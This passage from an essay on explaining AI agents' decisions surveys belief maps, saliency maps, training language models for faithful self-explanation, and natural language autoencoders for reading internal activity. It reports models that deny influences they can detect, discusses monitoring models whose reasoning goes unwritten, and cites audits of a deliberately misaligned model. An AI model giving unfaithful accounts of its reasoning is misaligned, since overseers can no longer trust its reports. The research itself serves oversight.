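$$Q(s_t,a_t)\leftarrow Q(s_t,a_t)+\alpha\big(r+\gamma\,Q(s_{t+1},a^*)-Q(s_t,a_t)\big)$$

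Yau and colleagues add a "belief map", **H**, which estimates how often the agent will visit each state and take each action there. With discounting, later visits count for less. The map follows the same rule, except that a 1 in the place for the current state and action replaces the reward:

$$\mathbf{H}(s_t,a_t)\leftarrow \mathbf{H}(s_t,a_t)+\alpha\big(\mathbf{1}_{s_t,a_t}+\gamma\,\mathbf{H}(s_{t+1},a^*)-\mathbf{H}(s_t,a_t)\big)$$

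Multiplying each entry in the map by its reward and adding up the results gives exactly the Q-value. If the map entries and Q-values all start at 0, this sum equals the Q-value at the start, and each update changes both in the same way, so they stay equal.

The map for a delivery robot that knows the corridor would contain four moves, half a slip and one delivery. Multiplying these by their rewards gives −4 − 4 + 10 = 2. For the robot that never entered the corridor, that part of the map would be blank. An engineer could see at once that this robot has no expectations about the corridor and that the wet floor did not affect its choice.

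The map can also show that an agent's expectations are wrong. One blackjack agent was trained well, and another was trained on a small, fixed set of recorded games. The second agent's map overstated how often it would go bust after taking another card, which explains why it stopped taking cards too early. In a taxi-driving game, comparing the maps for the best and second-best actions showed that the agent had found two equally good routes.

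However, someone has to decide to keep the map before training begins, and the map grows quickly because every combination of state and action needs an entry for every other combination. A robot with 1,000 states and four actions has 4,000 Q-values but would need 16 million map entries. Neural networks can approximate the map, but they start from random values, so the guarantee no longer holds. Yau and colleagues suggest recording expectations about a few human concepts instead of every state. An explanation of a chess program's move could then be that the program expects a knight to be pinned later. Lin and colleagues do something similar with agents that choose actions using readable predictions about features that a designer picks.

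### The case for explaining afterwards

Researchers who explain agents after training can reply that most existing agents were trained without anyone recording a belief map. They also don't promise a complete account. Sreedharan and colleagues model only the states near the agent's plan and the user's proposal, attach a probability to each explanation, and want the system to give no explanation when that probability is below a threshold.

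This is a good answer to the problem with averages because a local model is fitted to the situation the porter asked about, so it can't get a high score from 95 routine trips while failing on the five detours. Giving no explanation is also better than guessing, at least if the porter can ask someone else.

The probability measures the program's confidence in a claim about the task, for example that crossing a wet stretch costs at least 5. It doesn't address the case of the robot that never trained in the corridor. With enough samples, the probability could reach 99% even though the wet floor played no part in that robot's choice. Raising the threshold wouldn't help, because everything the program measures is already correct.

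Before giving the wet floor as the reason, the program could also check it by putting the robot at the same junction in a simulation with a dry floor. If the robot still went the long way, the program could report that the corridor is wet but that drying it wouldn't change the route. The check only requires running the policy, so it works on existing agents. However, it tests the robot's behaviour rather than the process behind it, so a robot might pass because it reacts to reflections on the tiles, which disappear along with the water.

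### Highlighted parts of an image

The same question applies to saliency maps for agents that work from images. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (Zuo, Khan and colleagues, 2025) criticises the common approach of altering one small region at a time and measuring how much the agent's choice shifts, because it misses the effect of regions that matter only in combination. When an agent playing Super Mario Bros saw only what two such methods had highlighted, it chose its original action just 16.9% of the time. With the same two methods, an agent in a driving simulation did so more than 90% of the time, so the problem depends heavily on the task.

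VisionMask trains a separate network to highlight, for each possible action, the regions of an image that lead the agent to choose that action when everything else is replaced with background. The unhighlighted regions should give the agent no preference among actions, and a penalty keeps the highlighted area small. On held-out test images, the agent chose its original action from the highlighted regions alone in 87.8% to 99.6% of cases, depending on the game.

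That is a real test of fidelity, but it measures almost the same thing the network was trained to achieve. It also needs the penalty on area, since a map that highlighted the whole image would score 100%. One older method highlighted nearly the whole image and scored between 80.5% and 92.6%. A map also shows where the agent's evidence is but not how the agent interpreted it. The porter could see the middle of the corridor highlighted without learning whether the robot expects a slip there or has learned to avoid grey tiles. In a survey of 63 people, over 89% found VisionMask's maps helpful, but the survey didn't test what they had understood.

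### Agents that explain themselves

People can ask a language model why it did something, but the answer may sound convincing and still leave out whatever determined its action. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, July 2026) reports an attempt to correct this through training.

Researchers tested each explanation by inserting words into a question. In one example, Jordan stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and a model has to choose whether Jordan wants to be helpful or to take credit. If the model answers "to be helpful" but switches to "to take credit" when the word "secretly" is inserted, that word influenced the answer. A faithful explanation mentions the inserted words if they changed the answer and leaves them out if they didn't. During training, the researchers rewarded the model whenever its explanation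 met this rule.

The score is the correlation, across many questions, between whether an insertion influenced the model and whether the model mentioned it. A score of 1 is perfect, and a model that mentions every insertion, or none, gets 0. Half the insertions were influential and half were irrelevant. If a model omitted influential insertions as often as it mentioned irrelevant ones, a score of 0.664 would mean it was right about 83% of the time.

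Two small models started near zero and reached these scores on new questions of the kinds they had trained on:

| What the researchers inserted | Llama3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| A random word | 0.536 | 0.404 |
| A hint, such as what a teacher believes | 0.664 | 0.607 |

Scores reached 0.691 on question sets the models had not trained on, but training on one kind of insertion helped little with the other. The best score across kinds was 0.178, from a Llama model trained on random words and tested on hints.

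Cheah and colleagues also trained models only on yes-or-no questions about whether an insertion had changed their answer. Those models became much better at answering such questions, but when explaining an answer in words, they often denied an influence that they could detect. The paper gives the same pair of scores, 0.664 and 0.607, for detecting hints and for disclosing them, so one of the pairs may be a mistake.

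The models may not have learned to report how they actually decide. Before training, the researchers labelled which insertions were influential, and they didn't update these labels as the models changed, so some of the improvement may have come from the models' answers shifting towards the labels. The models also wrote each explanation in a new context, after receiving the question and their own answer. They were predicting what had influenced a decision, much as an outside observer would, rather than reporting on it as it happened.

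### Turning internal activity into text

Another approach translates a model's internal activity into text instead of relying on what the model writes about itself. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), from the AI company Anthropic, does this with two language models. One turns a list of numbers from inside the target model into a description, and the other tries to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. Both are trained to bring the rebuilt numbers closer to the originals, and the finished systems recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the original numbers.

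This training rewards descriptions that carry information about the numbers, but it doesn't require them to be true. Some contain false details. If a text mentions a historical dynasty, for example, the description may name a king who doesn't appear in the text. The researchers found that the general theme is usually right, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring words.

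The researchers also tested whether the descriptions were connected to the model's behaviour. Before writing the second line of a rhyme, Claude Opus 4.6 appeared to be planning to end it with "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to be about a mouse, converted it back into numbers and used the difference to alter the model's activity. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time. This is evidence about the process behind the choice, which comparing behaviour could not provide. The failures also show how incomplete the description was.

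Such descriptions helped researchers find out why an early version of the same model sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers.

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) wrote that methods for monitoring a model's internal activity aren't yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence, although they can help find problems that people would miss by reading only what the model writes. These methods are increasingly needed because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey gives the example of Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this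 way.

### Tests that would settle the dispute

To find out whether an explanation is true of an agent, researchers need agents whose reasons they already know. They could train three delivery robots that all take the long way around a wet corridor with grey tiles, each for a different reason:

| Why the robot avoids the corridor | Route if someone dries the floor | Route if someone replaces the tiles |
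|---|---|---|
| It has learned what slips cost | Corridor | Long way |
| It never trained there | Long way | Long way |
| It has learned only to avoid grey tiles | Long way | Corridor |

Each method would then have to explain the same trip for all three robots, without information about how the robots were trained. A method that describes only the task would give the same explanation for all three. If a method captures the agent's reasons, its explanation should be different for each robot, and people who read the explanations should be able to predict the entries in the last two columns.

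The questions should come from people who have watched the robots, so that the score reflects the trips that puzzle them rather than the average trip. Researchers should also report how often each method gives no answer, since a method that answers only easy questions can look very accurate. Shortening the explanations step by step would show how simple they can get before readers' predictions start to fail.

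Tests with planted faults are practical. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave their tool to AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model from an earlier study, and these agents found the root cause more often than agents without the tool. A similar comparison of belief maps with methods applied after training would show whether recording expectations is worthwhile. If the later methods predicted the robots' routes as well as belief maps did, engineers could keep training agents as they do now. If those methods confidently gave the wet floor as the reason for all three robots' routes, designers should present their answers to porters as facts about the building, not as the robot's reasons.
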